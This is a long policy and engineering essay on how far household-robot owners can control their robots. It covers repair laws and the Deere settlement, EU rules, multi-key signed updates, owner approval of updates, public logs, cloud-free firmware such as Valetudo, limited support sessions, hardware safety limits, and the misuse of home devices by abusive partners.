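The Massachusetts compromise suits household robots well. If a robot has a service port behind a panel, a repairer can read its fault codes, approve a new battery or reinstall its software in the owner's home. An attacker would have to enter each home to misuse the port, which makes it hard to attack many robots. Local access also weakens Yarbo's case for keeping a tunnel, since a nearby shop could do some of the work that the company's staff now log in remotely to do.

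Even a good service port avoids only part of the remote risk, because the robot can still take updates and commands from its maker's servers. Someone inside the home, such as a guest or a violent partner, could also use the port to turn the robot against the owner.

A cable is safer than Bluetooth, which works through walls and left the HOBOT window cleaner open to anyone in range. If a maker prefers wireless access, it could require someone to press a button on the robot before each session. The repairer would still need a way to prove that she had the owner's permission, and the robot must be able to check this without relying on the maker's server.

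### US repair laws and the John Deere settlement

*Unlocking the Right to Repair*, by the law firm Faegre Drinker, counts 13 states with repair laws, while the news site Techdirt's *Colorado Sees First Lawsuit Under 'Right To Repair' Law* (2026) lists eight. Some of the laws cover only cars or wheelchairs, so a robot owner can learn little from either number.

States with right-to-repair laws for consumer electronics include California, Minnesota, New York, Oregon, Colorado and Washington. Similar laws in Connecticut and Texas were due to take effect in July and September 2026, respectively, according to Morgan Lewis' *Navigating the Right to Repair Landscape in 2026* (2026). In 2024 Oregon became the first state to ban parts pairing. For products made since the start of 2025, a maker may not use pairing to disable a working replacement part, reduce the product's performance or show misleading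 warnings. Colorado also bans the practice.

Oregon's law covers electronic products that people generally use at home, with some exceptions, so it should cover a robot vacuum. New York's law excludes home appliances and yard equipment, which could rule out both a Roomba and a Yarbo. Enforcement has barely begun. Techdirt reported the first lawsuit under Colorado's law in September 2026 and found no enforcement in the other states it listed.

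The federal government's main repair case concerned tractors. In January 2025 the FTC and several states sued Deere & Company, the maker of John Deere farm equipment. They alleged that Deere had illegally monopolized repairs by giving its full diagnostic software only to authorized dealers. Deere called the suit baseless. The two sides settled on July 8, 2026.

For ten years, Deere must offer farmers and independent shops the same repair resources as its dealers, on fair and reasonable terms. According to the FTC, these include resources for reading and clearing fault codes, reprogramming electronic components, and pairing new parts with a machine. Deere may therefore keep parts pairing as long as farmers and independent shops can do it too, whereas Oregon prohibits makers from using it to block a part at all. Deere must supply the resources by the end of 2026, according to the FTC's chairman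 (Ferguson, 2026).

Deere will also pay the five states $1 million, and in April it agreed to a separate $99 million settlement with farmers (Raza, 2026, *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment*). The FTC settlement becomes binding when a judge signs it. The agency's case page, *Federal Trade Commission, Plaintiff v. Deere & Company, Defendant*, lists the case as pending.

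Earlier voluntary agreements to open up farm repairs had few means of enforcement, and the promised tools were often missing, inferior or too expensive, according to 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement*. A robot maker's pledge offered in place of a law could have the same problems. The Deere settlement doesn't directly help robot owners, because it binds only Deere. The case also never reached judgment, so no court decided that withholding repair software is illegal.

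### The three European laws

The European Union has gone further than the United States in regulating connected products.

| Law | When it applies | Household robots |
|---|---|---|
| Repair directive (2024) | July 31, 2026 | Partly; the duty to repair doesn't yet reach robot vacuums |
| Data Act (2023) | September 12, 2025; design rules for products put on the market after September 12, 2026 | Yes, if they connect and collect data |
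| Cyber Resilience Act (2024) | Reporting of exploited flaws since September 11, 2026; most other duties from December 11, 2027 | Yes, if they connect to a network or another device |

The repair directive requires makers to repair certain products at a reasonable price after the guarantee has ended. They may not use software or hardware to obstruct repairs without a legitimate reason, such as protecting intellectual property. The duty covers a fixed list of products, including washing machines, phones and vacuum cleaners. But for vacuum cleaners the list refers to a 2013 regulation that expressly excludes robot models, so the duty does not cover them while that regulation remains in place. Robots do benefit from another rule in the directive, which extends the seller's guarantee by a year if the customer chooses repair over replacement.

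The Data Act gives users access to the data their connected products generate, and lets them send it to a repair shop of their choice. A maker needs a contract with the user to use non-personal data from the product. An owner could use the act to obtain a robot's fault codes and motor readings. The act doesn't entitle her to send commands to the robot or see its source code, so it avoids the dispute over commands that has been litigated in Massachusetts.

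The Cyber Resilience Act covers updates in the most detail. Makers must be able to fix security flaws through updates, including, "where applicable", automatic ones that are on by default. Owners must get notice of available updates, be able to postpone them temporarily, and have a clear and easy way to opt out of automatic installation.

Another provision requires makers to supply new security updates separately from updates that change functions, "where technically feasible". This might have helped owners of the "drunken" Roombas in 2021. Separating the two kinds of update is almost always possible but costs money, and a maker may claim that its software is too entangled to do it. The provision's effect therefore depends largely on how strictly regulators read "technically feasible".

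Makers must normally provide security fixes for at least five years, or for the product's expected lifetime if that is shorter. The update rules don't cover robots put on the market before December 11, 2027 unless the maker later modifies them substantially.

### Whether an owner can refuse a change in behavior

None of these laws clearly lets an owner keep both a robot's old behavior and all its services. The Cyber Resilience Act lets owners opt out of automatic security updates, but those who do stay exposed to attackers. The act gives them no similar right to decline new functions, and it has no consent procedure for changes a maker makes on its own servers. UN Regulation 156 doesn't give car owners a right to refuse updates either.

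One clause in the Cyber Resilience Act might go further, because it requires products to protect their programs, commands and settings against modification "not authorised by the user". Since the clause refers to the user rather than the maker, a court could read it to mean that a maker needs the owner's permission before it changes how her robot moves. Lawmakers were evidently thinking of hackers, though, and a maker would say that the owner authorized its updates by accepting the terms of service. No court has had reason to decide this yet, because the clause doesn't apply until December 2027.

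European consumer law offers a little more. The preamble to the EU's 2019 directive on the sale of goods says consumers should remain free to choose whether to install updates. Judges can use the preamble to interpret the directive, but it creates no right by itself. A buyer who skips a necessary update may also lose the right to complain about the resulting fault.

A companion directive on digital services lets a customer cancel within 30 days without penalty if a company's change makes a service noticeably worse, unless the company lets her keep the unchanged version at no extra cost. This could apply to a cloud subscription that an owner bought separately, but not to firmware sold as part of the robot. Cancelling is also a poor remedy if the robot depends on the service, since a talking robot like Moxie could stop talking once its owner cancels.

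## Updates that need the owner's approval

Where the law gives owners no clear right to refuse a change, a maker could build in owner approval, a technical rule that lets a change take effect only if the owner has authorized it. Engineers have already worked out how to divide authority over updates among several parties, but mainly to protect makers from thieves and from the makers' own staff.

### Several keys instead of one

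If a robot trusts a single signing key, whoever steals that key can install any software on it. The Update Framework, a free specification begun in 2009, limits the damage a stolen key can do by dividing the maker's authority into four roles, each of which has its own keys and signs a small file of information about the software.

- The targets role lists the approved software files and their hashes.
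- The snapshot role lists the current version of each targets file, so that a robot can't receive a mixture of files that never belonged together.
- The timestamp role confirms, at short intervals, which snapshot is the newest, so that nobody can hide a new release for long.
- The root role names the keys that the robot should trust for all four roles, and can replace them.

A role can have several keys and require a minimum number of signatures, called a threshold. The deployment guide for Uptane, a version of the framework for vehicles, gives the example of eight administrators, at least five of whom must sign the root file. A thief with one key or a single malicious employee then can't change the file alone. The timestamp key has to stay on a server because an automated process uses it constantly, but the maker can keep the root keys offline, for instance on a USB stick in a safe deposit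 box.

The table assumes that the thief can also answer the robot's requests for updates, perhaps by taking over the download server.

| Keys stolen | What the thief can do |
|---|---|
| One targets key, where three signatures are necessary | Nothing |
| Timestamp | Hide new updates for a while |
| Timestamp and snapshot | Also offer approved files in combinations the maker never released |
| Timestamp, snapshot and enough targets keys | Install any software, until the maker replaces the keys |
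| Enough root keys | Replace every other key and install any software |

The Update Framework advises makers to assume that anyone who steals enough root keys has already taken over the affected machines.

Uptane also divides the work between two servers. The Image repository holds the software, and the maker can keep the repository's most important keys offline. The Director decides which software each vehicle should install, and needs most of its keys online to answer each vehicle. The car's main computer installs only software that both have signed. A thief with the Director's online keys could make it install genuine programs that don't work together, but could not add a program of his own. Some small computers in cars can check only one signature, the Director's, so the thief could install anything on them.

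Recovering from a serious theft of signing keys is expensive. The Uptane guide recommends updating vehicles by hand afterwards, for example at a dealership, because the maker can't easily be sure that a remote update will repair a hijacked computer. A robot maker without local workshops would have to send technicians or ask owners to mail their robots back.

Lorch, Larraz and colleagues, who checked Uptane's security properties mathematically, say it is widely considered the next standard for updating car software. The guide states that, by default, dealers, mechanics, fleet managers and end users have no input, and cites "legal considerations" among the good reasons for this. The maker normally holds the keys or decides which suppliers may sign, and Uptane's scope excludes malicious software inside a trusted package. If a robot maker used Uptane and its managers decided that the robot should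 record more sound, its staff could produce all the necessary signatures.

The guide makes an exception for large customers, such as rental companies and armies. A fleet manager can run its own Director, and its vehicles then install only software that both the maker and the fleet manager have signed. Ruter, the Oslo transport company that wanted to hold back updates to its buses, could use this arrangement. A household could be treated as a fleet of one robot, with the owner's phone replacing the fleet manager's server. This is mathematically possible, but the maker has to agree to it. No household robot is publicly known to offer it.

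### Existing places for an owner's signature

The IETF's working group on device updates, known as SUIT, has designed a format that could carry an owner's approval. *A Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)-based Serialization Format* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2026) describes the format, which was still a draft in June 2026. Every update comes with a manifest, a signed description of which devices the update suits and how to install it. A device can require signatures from parties with different kinds of authority, so a robot could require one from the maker, as author, and one from the operator. The format doesn't specify who the operator is. In a factory it would be the company running the machines, but a robot maker could name itself as the operator of every robot it sells.

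The manifest can also include an explanation for people to read. A management server can remove this text to reduce data use without invalidating the signature, so a robot may receive an update with no explanation for its owner. The manifest keeps a hash of the text, which prevents anyone from substituting a different explanation later. Another obstacle to owner approval is the IETF's preference for unattended updates. It prefers them partly because many connected devices have no screen or buttons for requesting approval, but robot vacuum owners already have an app that could do this. No household robot is publicly known to require an owner's signature in the SUIT format.

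Matter, a standard that lets smart-home products from different companies work together, has covered robot vacuums since 2023. Under its update process, a device checks for new software with a provider, often a hub in the home. Nordic Semiconductor's *Matter OTA* says the device needs the user's consent before it applies the software. The message format is less strict about consent. A device can report that it can ask for consent, but this field is optional and defaults to false in the copy of Matter's data model kept by Pigweed, a collection of software for small devices. The provider can reply that consent is necessary, but matter.js, a programming library, lists that field as optional too.

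According to Google's *Overview of OTA*, devices linked to a Matter hub but not registered in Google's developer console get updates automatically. That would fit Nordic's description only if general consent at set-up is enough. Matter conveys consent as a message without a signature, so when the provider collects the consent, the robot has to rely on the provider's report. Makers can also use their own update methods, so a buyer can't tell from a Matter logo on the box who approves a robot's updates.

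Android Verified Boot, the secure boot system for Android phones, has a place for the user's own key. Android Open Source Project's *Device state* specifies that nobody can set this key before the user gets the device. The phone should then start software signed with either the built-in key or the user's key, and warn the user whenever it starts software signed with the user's key. According to Android Open Source Project's *Boot flow*, relocking the phone's startup program erases all personal data so that a stranger can't get at it.

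Accepting either the owner's signature or the maker's lets an owner run software that the maker never approved, but it doesn't give her a veto, because the maker's signature still works alone. Owner approval requires both signatures. Some household robots run Android, but none is publicly known to let its owner install a signing key.

OpenTitan, an open design for a security chip, comes closer to giving the owner a veto over updates. The chip's creator signs the first programs that run when a device starts. OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* describes how those programs then check the next stage against the keys of the chip's owner. To sell the device, the owner unlocks it and signs the buyer's keys. OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* notes that the creator can endorse a new owner but can't unlock a chip that the current owner has locked. This limits the creator's control, which the other designs mostly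 fail to do, but the creator can still update one of the programs that do the checking.

OpenTitan defines the "owner" as whoever may sign code for the chip, which in a robot would probably be the maker rather than the buyer. The maker could transfer ownership to the buyer at the sale, but would then need the buyer's signature on every release. No household robot is publicly known to work this way.

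Any of these designs also needs the robot to identify its owner reliably. *Towards Tackling Application Logic Flaws through Autonomous Formal-Logic Modeling and Automated Reasoning* (2026) describes iRobot's method. The user presses a button on the robot, and the app sends the robot a secret, which the robot passes on to iRobot's cloud. If someone then presents the same secret to the cloud, it records them as the owner. The button is a good precaution because a stranger far away can't press it. But the record of ownership is in the maker's database, and a maker that can edit it could approve its own updates. The robot should therefore store the owner's public key itself and accept a new one only after someone has pressed the button. A thief or a violent partner could also press it, so the robot should notify the previous owner and wait a few days before accepting the new key.

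### Public logs and reproducible builds

An owner who approves an update can't tell whether other households are getting the same one. A public log would let outsiders check. It lists the hash of every release, and the maker can add entries, but nobody can remove one unnoticed. The robot rejects any software that arrives without proof that its hash is in the log. If the maker builds a special version for one household, it must publish that version's hash, where anyone can see that the same model has two versions, or the robot will reject the software.

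The proof is short because the log joins its hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single top hash remains. In a log with a million entries, a robot needs only about 20 hashes to confirm that one entry is in the log. The log's operator could still show one robot a false list. To prevent this, independent organizations called witnesses can sign the top hash after checking that no earlier entries were changed or removed, and the robot can require several of their signatures.

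Google has kept a public log of system software for its Pixel phones since 2021. No household robot is publicly known to check such a log. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a proposal for controlling AI chips, explains why signatures alone can't replace one. A company can easily prove that it signed an update by showing the signature, but it would have great difficulty proving that it had not signed another. Robots that check a log would reject an update that was signed secretly and left out of the log.

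People can use logs to check whether homes get different software, but not what the software does. In 2018, attackers used ASUS's update system to give the same program to everyone who downloaded it, and the program contained the list of its targets. Reproducible builds make it easier to check what software does. Normally, compiling the same source code twice gives slightly different files, because the computer inserts details such as the time. Developers can remove those variations, so that anyone who compiles the source gets exactly the maker's file. An inspector can then read the source code, compile it and compare the resulting file's hash with the one in the log. The developers of Debian, a free operating system, have made most of its packages reproducible. A robot maker that wants to keep its source secret could show it to a few inspectors under a confidentiality agreement, though the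 public would have to trust them.

Learned policies are harder to verify because training the same network twice seldom produces identical weights, and the maker may be unwilling to share the training recordings from customers' homes. A log could show that every home received the same weights, but not whether those weights make the robot behave differently when it sees a particular object, such as a blue cup.

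### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A maker has 100,000 robots, all of them online, and each robot enforces two rules. It installs a security fix automatically if the maker and an independent reviewer have both signed it. It installs a change to movement, recording or remote access only if the maker and the robot's owner have both signed it. (*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* similarly suggests different numbers of signatures for different types of update.)

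Suppose the maker offers an update for 100,000 robots that keeps the microphone on while the robot cleans, and 95% of owners approve everything. The update goes onto 95,000 robots, so requiring the owner's signature prevents 5% of installations. If the rule also required the reviewer's signature, and the reviewer caught 60% of harmful changes, the expected number of affected robots would fall to 38,000, so on average the reviewer would prevent many more installations than the owners' signatures do.

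The average doesn't show that the 5,000 owners who refuse are fully protected, even if the reviewer misses the change or doesn't mind it. These owners can also warn everyone else. If each has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of recognizing the problem and reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^5,000, or about 99.3%. Their warning helps the other 95,000 only if it comes before installation, so the robots should wait a week after approval before installing the update. Delaying a new cleaning mode by a week does almost no harm.

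Owners who check updates can't warn others about a special version that the maker sends to a single household. That household's owner has a 95% chance of approving it, and nobody else sees it. A public log of updates is therefore most valuable to owners who approve everything.

Delays in installing security fixes are best measured in unpatched robot-days, where one robot going one day without the fix counts as one. Suppose the reviewer takes two days and robots install an automatic fix an average of one day after they are allowed to. Suppose also that if owners have to approve the fix, half do so after an average of three days, 30% after an average of 20 days, and 20% not at all during the first 90 days.

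| Rule | Calculation | Robot-days unpatched in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic, maker's signature only | 100,000 × 1 | 100,000 |
| Automatic, after the reviewer signs | 100,000 × 3 | 300,000 |
| Owner may postpone for up to 7 days | 50,000 × 3 + 50,000 × 7 | At most 500,000 |
| Owner must approve | 50,000 × 3 + 30,000 × 20 + 20,000 × 90 | 2,550,000 |

Waiting for owners leaves the fleet exposed for 8.5 times as many robot-days as waiting for the reviewer. About 70% of that exposure comes from the 20,000 owners who never answer, which is why a deadline helps so much. These figures depend on the invented delays, but manual approval would be worse whenever many people ignore the prompt.

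A dishonest maker would try to pass off a new recording function as a security fix. The reviewer's most important job would be to reject that label, and a reviewer whose income depends on the maker might not do it well. The robot can also block security packages from replacing the learned policy or the recording settings, although a fix deep in the operating system could bypass that block.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that an update can change how a device accepts later updates. If the maker and the reviewer could change the rules for accepting updates without the owner, they could use a single security fix to remove the need for her signature. Any change to these rules should therefore require all three signatures.

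### How long people put off updates

Studies of other products support the assumption that people are slow to install updates. In 2009 Thomas Duebendorfer and Stefan Frei checked Google's server logs to see which browser versions people were using. Three weeks after a release, 97% of active Chrome users had the new version, which Chrome installed silently. The figure was 85% for Firefox, which prompted its users, and 24% for Opera, whose users had to reinstall the whole program. The browsers attracted different kinds of people, so the method of updating may not explain the whole difference.

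A 2015 study by Antonio Nappa and colleagues followed 1,593 flaws in ten common programs on 8.4 million computers over five years. The median share of vulnerable computers that had the fix by the time attack code for a flaw appeared was at most 14%. Programs that updated automatically got their fixes significantly sooner.

The evidence is thinner for connected devices. *CROSSCON* (2024), which describes a security project for such devices, cites an analysis of 1,061,284 of them whose installed firmware was 19.2 months old on average. Old firmware is often a sign of neglect, but its age doesn't measure owners' delay, because the owner may have ignored updates or the maker may not have released any. No published study appears to have measured how long owners of household robots take to approve an update.

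These delays matter much less for updates that aren't security fixes, because a robot that drives the old way for another month is no easier to attack.

### Whether owners can judge an update

Hardly any owner could read a robot's source code, but few would need to, because an owner only has to decide whether she wants an update's consequences. She needs no expertise to understand a notice such as "The robot will record sound while it cleans", though the notice must be true and complete. The reviewer is responsible for checking that it is true.

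Owners may still approve updates without reading the requests. In 2013 Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt published a study of more than 25 million browser security warnings. Chrome users clicked past about 70% of warnings about a site's certificate, while Firefox users clicked past 33%. In both browsers, users clicked past less than 25% of warnings about malicious software and fake sites. So people pay attention to some warnings, and a warning's design probably affects how many people do. A robot that asked for approval twice a year, in one sentence, would get more careful answers than one that asked every week.

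An owner could also let someone she trusts decide on updates. If she installed the public key of a consumer organization or a technically minded relative instead of her own, the robot would wait for their signature. Uptane has a comparable option, in which a third party proposes a different set of updates and negotiates with the maker until they agree. The maker makes the final decision in that negotiation, whereas an owner's delegate could decline to sign.

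### Separating fixes from new functions

When makers bundle fixes with new functions, some people avoid both. In 2014 Kami Vaniea, Emilee Rader and Rick Wash reported on interviews with 37 non-expert Windows users. Some had stopped installing updates, including security updates, after an earlier one changed a program in ways they disliked. The sample is small, but the interviews suggest that owners might be more willing to accept security fixes if they could refuse new functions.

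*An assessment of the Commission's Proposal on Privacy and Electronic Communications* (2025) quotes the conditions European privacy regulators have proposed for installing security updates without the user's consent. The maker must package these updates separately and must not use them to change what the software does, including how it treats settings the user has chosen. It must also tell the user before each update, and the user must be able to turn off automatic installation. The Cyber Resilience Act's rule on separate security updates is weaker, since it applies only where separation is technically feasible.

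Makers can reasonably reply that choice creates flaws of its own. *Empowering IoT Firmware Secure Update with Customization Rights* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) examined how 200 connected devices from 23 vendors handle updates and found five previously unknown flaws caused by customization. One popular camera let users add their own scripts but checked the script files less strictly than the main software, so an attacker could hide commands in a file's name. The team also used a program to sort the update-related flaws published from 2020 to 2024 and attributed more than half to customization. Commercial vendors such as Cisco and TP-Link generally offered automatic updates and blocked old versions, while open projects such as OpenWrt, which makes router software, gave users more choice and fewer protections.

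Ten optional parts can make 1,024 combinations, far more than a maker could test. This is good evidence against letting owners assemble their own firmware from parts. It is much weaker evidence against owner approval, because an owner who accepts or rejects a complete, signed package creates no untested combination. The maker does have to keep security fixes working with older versions of the driving software. If it supports the latest three versions, it must test each fix three times. A maker could reasonably limit this expense by supporting each version for only a few years.

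### Changes that never pass through an update

All of this protection fails if the maker can get the same result from its servers. For example, a signature rule for firmware would not have protected the Eiliko toy's memory. An owner might also refuse an update that records more sound, and the maker could then switch on a recording function already in the software she accepted.

Carmakers face the same problem with what Uptane calls "dynamic directions", such as a setting that turns on navigation in some cars. The Director can send these on demand, but so can an attacker who takes over the Director. For computers that matter to security, the guide recommends moving such directions to the Image repository, where the offline keys protect them but changes take longer.

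A household robot could follow the same principle by sorting messages according to what they do. A command to clean the kitchen would need a signature from the owner's phone, which the server could pass along but not forge. Changing a setting that affects movement, recording or remote access would need the same approval as a firmware change with that effect. The server could change anything else without approval, such as the wording of a notification. The robot would have to refuse any message that contained a program to run, because a program might do things that no list of protected settings could cover.

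Checking signatures on updates doesn't cover software that runs on the maker's computers. If a language model in the cloud generates what a companion robot says to a child, the maker can replace the model overnight without sending the robot anything new to check. The owner can approve only the limits that the robot itself enforces on the instructions it receives, such as its top speed, the rooms it may enter and when its microphone is on.

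## Running and repairing a robot under the owner's control

An owner doesn't need to approve commands from the maker's servers if the robot never contacts those servers. Some people already run robot vacuums this way with Valetudo, free software that replaces the maker's cloud. Repairs are harder to manage without outside help. A robot that obeys only its owner can also still harm the people who live with its owner.

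### A vacuum without its maker's cloud

Makers write a vacuum's firmware to exchange messages with their servers. Valetudo runs on the vacuum's own computer and replaces those servers. The maker's firmware still reads the sensors and drives the wheels, so one user, quoted in Valetudo's guide for newcomers, called the program a "brain parasite". The owner controls the robot from a web page on the home network or through a home automation program.

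Most everyday functions remain, including live maps, cleaning of chosen rooms and no-go zones. Camera-based obstacle avoidance also works offline. According to Valetudo's *Frequently asked questions*, it could never have depended on the cloud, because a server's reply would arrive too late. Valetudo uses the internet only to set the clock, which the owner can prevent, and to check for new versions when the owner asks.

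An owner who switches to Valetudo permanently loses the maker's app. Valetudo keeps only one map, which is awkward in a house with more than one floor. Its developer, who goes by Hypfer, does not try to match every function of the makers' apps. To start the vacuum from work, the owner has to set up her own secure connection to her home network.

This arrangement ends the maker's commands, telemetry and remote disabling. It is also more reliable than blocking servers at the router. One iLife vacuum stopped working after such a block. But any flaws already in the maker's firmware remain, and the owner has to install later fixes herself. She also depends on a volunteer. Valetudo has no community of developers ("There is just me," Hypfer writes), although its license lets other people copy and continue the work.

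### Why installation needs a security flaw

Valetudo supports about 50 models, mostly from Dreame, Roborock, Xiaomi and Eureka. It runs on them only because the security researcher Dennis Giese found ways to root them. Makers usually fix the flaws he used soon after he publishes a method, so newer models are harder to root and some can't be rooted, according to Valetudo's list of robots.

Valetudo's *Rooting Essentials* divides the work into three stages. The owner first gains write access to the robot's storage, then makes that access survive a restart, and finally installs Valetudo and stops the maker's software from contacting the cloud. A mistake can permanently disable the robot. On most Dreame models, the owner connects a small adapter board without breaking a warranty seal, but she has to take many Roborock models apart completely.

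A buyer can't always tell in advance whether she can root a robot. Dreame has sold two identical-looking vacuums as the L20 Ultra, and only the serial number shows which one can be rooted. Roborock changed a memory chip in the Q7 Max around the middle of 2024, and the rooting method fails on the new chip. The buyer has to take the robot apart to see which chip it has, and by then she can't return it. A repair can also end the owner's control. Valetudo's *Buying Supported Robots* warns that circuit boards in the Dreame L10 and Z10 tend to fail, and that nobody can root the replacements.

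Owners should not need a security hole to control their own robot. Hypfer agrees, calling insecure devices a poor solution with "lots of collateral damage", and wants laws that require connected products to work without the cloud or with a cloud service the owner chooses. Makers could then fix every security flaw without taking control away from owners.

### Local control that makers allow

Some makers now offer limited local control through Matter, the smart-home standard. ECOVACS (2025) announced Matter support for its Deebot vacuums in April 2025. TP-Link's *What Controls Are Available to Tapo Vacuums via Matter?* lists a few core functions: starting a whole-home clean, changing the cleaning mode and checking whether the robot has docked. The Matic vacuum, which does all its mapping on the device, can also clean selected rooms through Matter, but its own app offers more, according to techyes'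 *Matic robot vacuum apple home matter*.

Matter gives the owner local access to the robot but doesn't remove the maker's access. Most of TP-Link's Matter vacuums also need the company's app for first set-up, so someone who buys one second-hand after the app is gone might never get it connected. Hypfer criticizes Matter for leaving owners dependent on makers' apps but calls it a small step forward.

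Robots with arms need much larger neural networks than vacuums do, and some of these networks can now run on the robot. *Vision Language Action Models in Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a review, lists a version of Google's Gemini Robotics that controls two-armed and humanoid robots from onboard hardware, and SmolVLA, which is small enough for an ordinary processor. Other designs still need a server. In *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026), a large network in the cloud interprets the scene and the instruction, and a small one on the robot combines that delayed result with the current camera image to choose each movement. A robot built this way would lose its ability to plan if the maker closed the server.

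A robot that runs its control policy on board can keep working through an outage or the maker's bankruptcy, but the maker can still replace that policy in the next update.

### A support session that the owner grants

Yarbo has promised a remote login that exists only when the owner asks for it. In a complete version, each session would start at the robot, allow only certain functions for a limited time, show that it is active, leave a record for the owner, and end when she turns a physical switch. The following repair is hypothetical, but it needs no new technology.

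1. A robot stops while unloading the dishwasher, lowers its arm and displays a fault code. Its screen reports that the elbow motor is at 95°C, but the motor feels cool.
2. The owner calls a repairer, who could work for the maker or a local shop. He asks to read the motor log and clear the fault, which should take 30 minutes. He doesn't ask for the cameras.
3. She turns the support switch on the robot's back and approves his request on its screen. The robot creates a login that only he can use and that expires after 30 minutes. An amber light comes on.
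4. The log shows that the temperature jumped by 50 degrees in one second. No motor heats up that fast, so he suspects a loose sensor cable. She opens a panel, pushes the cable back in, and he clears the fault.
5. He wants to move the arm to check the repair. His first request didn't cover movement, so the robot asks her again. She sends the children out of the kitchen and approves one slow test.
6. The robot records each of his commands and copies the record to her phone as he works, so he can't erase it afterwards.
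7. After 18 minutes she turns the switch off. The connection ends, the light goes out and the robot deletes the login.

The switch has to break an electrical connection. If software only reads its position, an update could make the robot ignore it. Ordinary commands and support logins often share one Wi-Fi radio, so the maker would have to give support a separate radio or let the switch take the whole robot offline. If the robot has a mobile connection, the switch must disconnect that too. If the repair needs new software, the robot should receive it as a normal signed update that the owner approves, because a repairer who could install programs could leave one on the robot afterwards.

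None of this protects an owner who grants a session to a criminal. Quick Assist, a Windows program, lets a helper control someone's computer after that person enters a code and agrees. Microsoft reported in May 2024 that criminals posing as technical support had talked people into granting such sessions and then installed ransomware. Limiting what a session can do helps more than adding another prompt, because a fraudster who can read only a motor log gains very little.

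### Limits that an update cannot loosen

An update can remove any limit that the robot's main computer enforces. A maker can therefore enforce limits with a safety controller, a small second computer between the main computer and the motors. It measures speed and force with its own sensors and cuts the power when either is too high. The main computer must not be able to reprogram the safety controller, so changing the limits should require someone to open the robot and connect a cable.

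Factories already use similar protection. The Danish company Universal Robots builds arms that work beside people and have a dedicated safety system to limit their speed and force. A password protects the safety settings, and the screen displays a short code that changes if anyone alters them. But a slow, gentle robot can still pour boiling water on someone or unlock the door for a stranger, and a robot that lifts adults out of bed needs enough force to injure them.

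Hardware switches can disable cameras and microphones. Purism's Librem 5 phone has one that cuts power to both. Amazon's Astro, a home robot on wheels, has a button that turns off its cameras, microphones and movement. Such a button protects residents from the maker only if it works without software.

Switching off a robot's microphone doesn't guarantee that it can't pick up sound, because other sensors can sometimes do so. In 2020, researchers in Singapore and the United States used a robot vacuum's laser rangefinder to detect the tiny vibrations that sound from a loudspeaker caused in nearby objects, such as a trash can. Their software recognized spoken digits about 90% of the time. The experiment used a limited vocabulary in controlled conditions, so it doesn't show that vacuums can follow a conversation. A camera switch also has limits. It is least useful while the robot is working, because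 many robots need their cameras to get around.

ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machinery, requires a person to reset the stop by hand where someone activated it, and the reset must not restart the machine. Yarbo's stop would not meet the standard if Makris is right that a remote user can release it. Even a stop that meets the standard depends on someone reaching the button, which a toddler or a person pinned under the robot may be unable to do. A humanoid can't stand without power, so it should sit or kneel, if it can, before the stop cuts its power.

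### When residents disagree

All these protections depend on the owner acting in the interests of everyone at home. Research on other smart devices gives good reason to doubt that owners always will. Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues (2023), in *It’s the Equivalent of Feeling Like You’re in Jail*, interviewed 17 people who support victims of partner abuse in the United States and three survivors. The interviewees described 39 cases. Abusers had watched partners through shared cameras, changed the temperature remotely and locked one partner out by changing the door code.

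The devices seldom showed who had done what. One woman was sure her partner was controlling the thermostat but could not prove it. A survivor who still lived in the family home asked Amazon to disconnect a video doorbell from an absent partner's account, and learned that this required the partner's password. Unplugging a device could be dangerous, because the abuser might notice and retaliate. The study is small and most of its accounts are second-hand, so it can't show how common this abuse is. It does explain well why the abuse is hard for victims to stop.

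*Abuse Vectors* (Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues, 2023), by much of the same team, drew on a wider web search. The researchers ran 25,000 Google searches, examined 320 of the resulting pages and found 162 relevant. These pages described 32 types of device that people had used, or could use, to spy on or harass others. Partners were the most frequent targets, but 16 pages mentioned roommates and eight mentioned hired workers such as nannies. The researchers accepted plausible claims without testing them.

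Household robots are not among the 32 types, perhaps because of the search terms or because few people owned capable robots in 2021. They would fit well in the category that most worried the researchers, "Intended Use", in which the abuser doesn't need to hack the product because it already lets its owner watch or disturb someone. Robotics researchers have begun to anticipate such abuse, and Winkle's *(Re-)Thinking Who, What and How in HRI* lists a 2024 typology of the ways abusers might use robots.

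Employees have even less say than partners. *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 domestic workers in the UK, including nannies and cleaners. Employers chose and configured the devices, and employment agencies' vague contracts made it harder for workers to object. Devices could also retain data about workers after they left the job. *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (2026) found a similar imbalance in Jordan, where a regulator told the researchers that oversight of such devices was "effectively absent".

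Local control doesn't solve this problem, and it may give more power to whoever runs the home network. When the maker runs the robot, a victim can at least call its support line. A better rule would let any resident reduce what the robot can do to her, but require everyone affected to agree before it can do more. Anyone could stop the robot or switch off its camera without an account. Live viewing would turn on a light and a sound that the account holder can't disable, and any resident could check who had watched through the robot's camera or driven it. Sending it into a tenant's or live-in carer's bedroom would need that person's consent.

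Under this rule, an abuser can force a partner to consent, and could harm a disabled resident by stopping the robot that the resident depends on. A person who receives care from a robot should be able to restart it at once.

Changing owners is harder still. The previous section suggested that a robot should warn its old owner and wait a few days before accepting a new one, which deters thieves. But if a woman's violent husband has moved out, the warning would tell him what she was doing and the delay would leave him in control. The robot could have a button that immediately ends everyone's remote access without sending an alert, while transferring ownership would still take several days. He might notice that he had lost access, but he could no longer watch her through the robot.

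### What owner control costs

Makers' warnings about unsafe repairs apply even more to an owner with full access, who could also raise a mower's speed. A separate safety controller prevents the most dangerous changes while leaving the owner free to change the maps, the voice and the cloud connection.

Theft is also a concern, because a maker can refuse service to a stolen robot only if the robot contacts it. In the year after Apple let owners lock stolen iPhones in 2013, iPhone thefts fell by about 25% in New York and 40% in San Francisco, according to officials who had campaigned for such locks. Other changes may have contributed, but a lock plausibly makes a stolen machine worth less. The owner could hold the key instead of the maker. A robot that couldn't be used after a factory reset without her key would be just as useless to a thief, although she would need a safe backup in case she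 lost the key.

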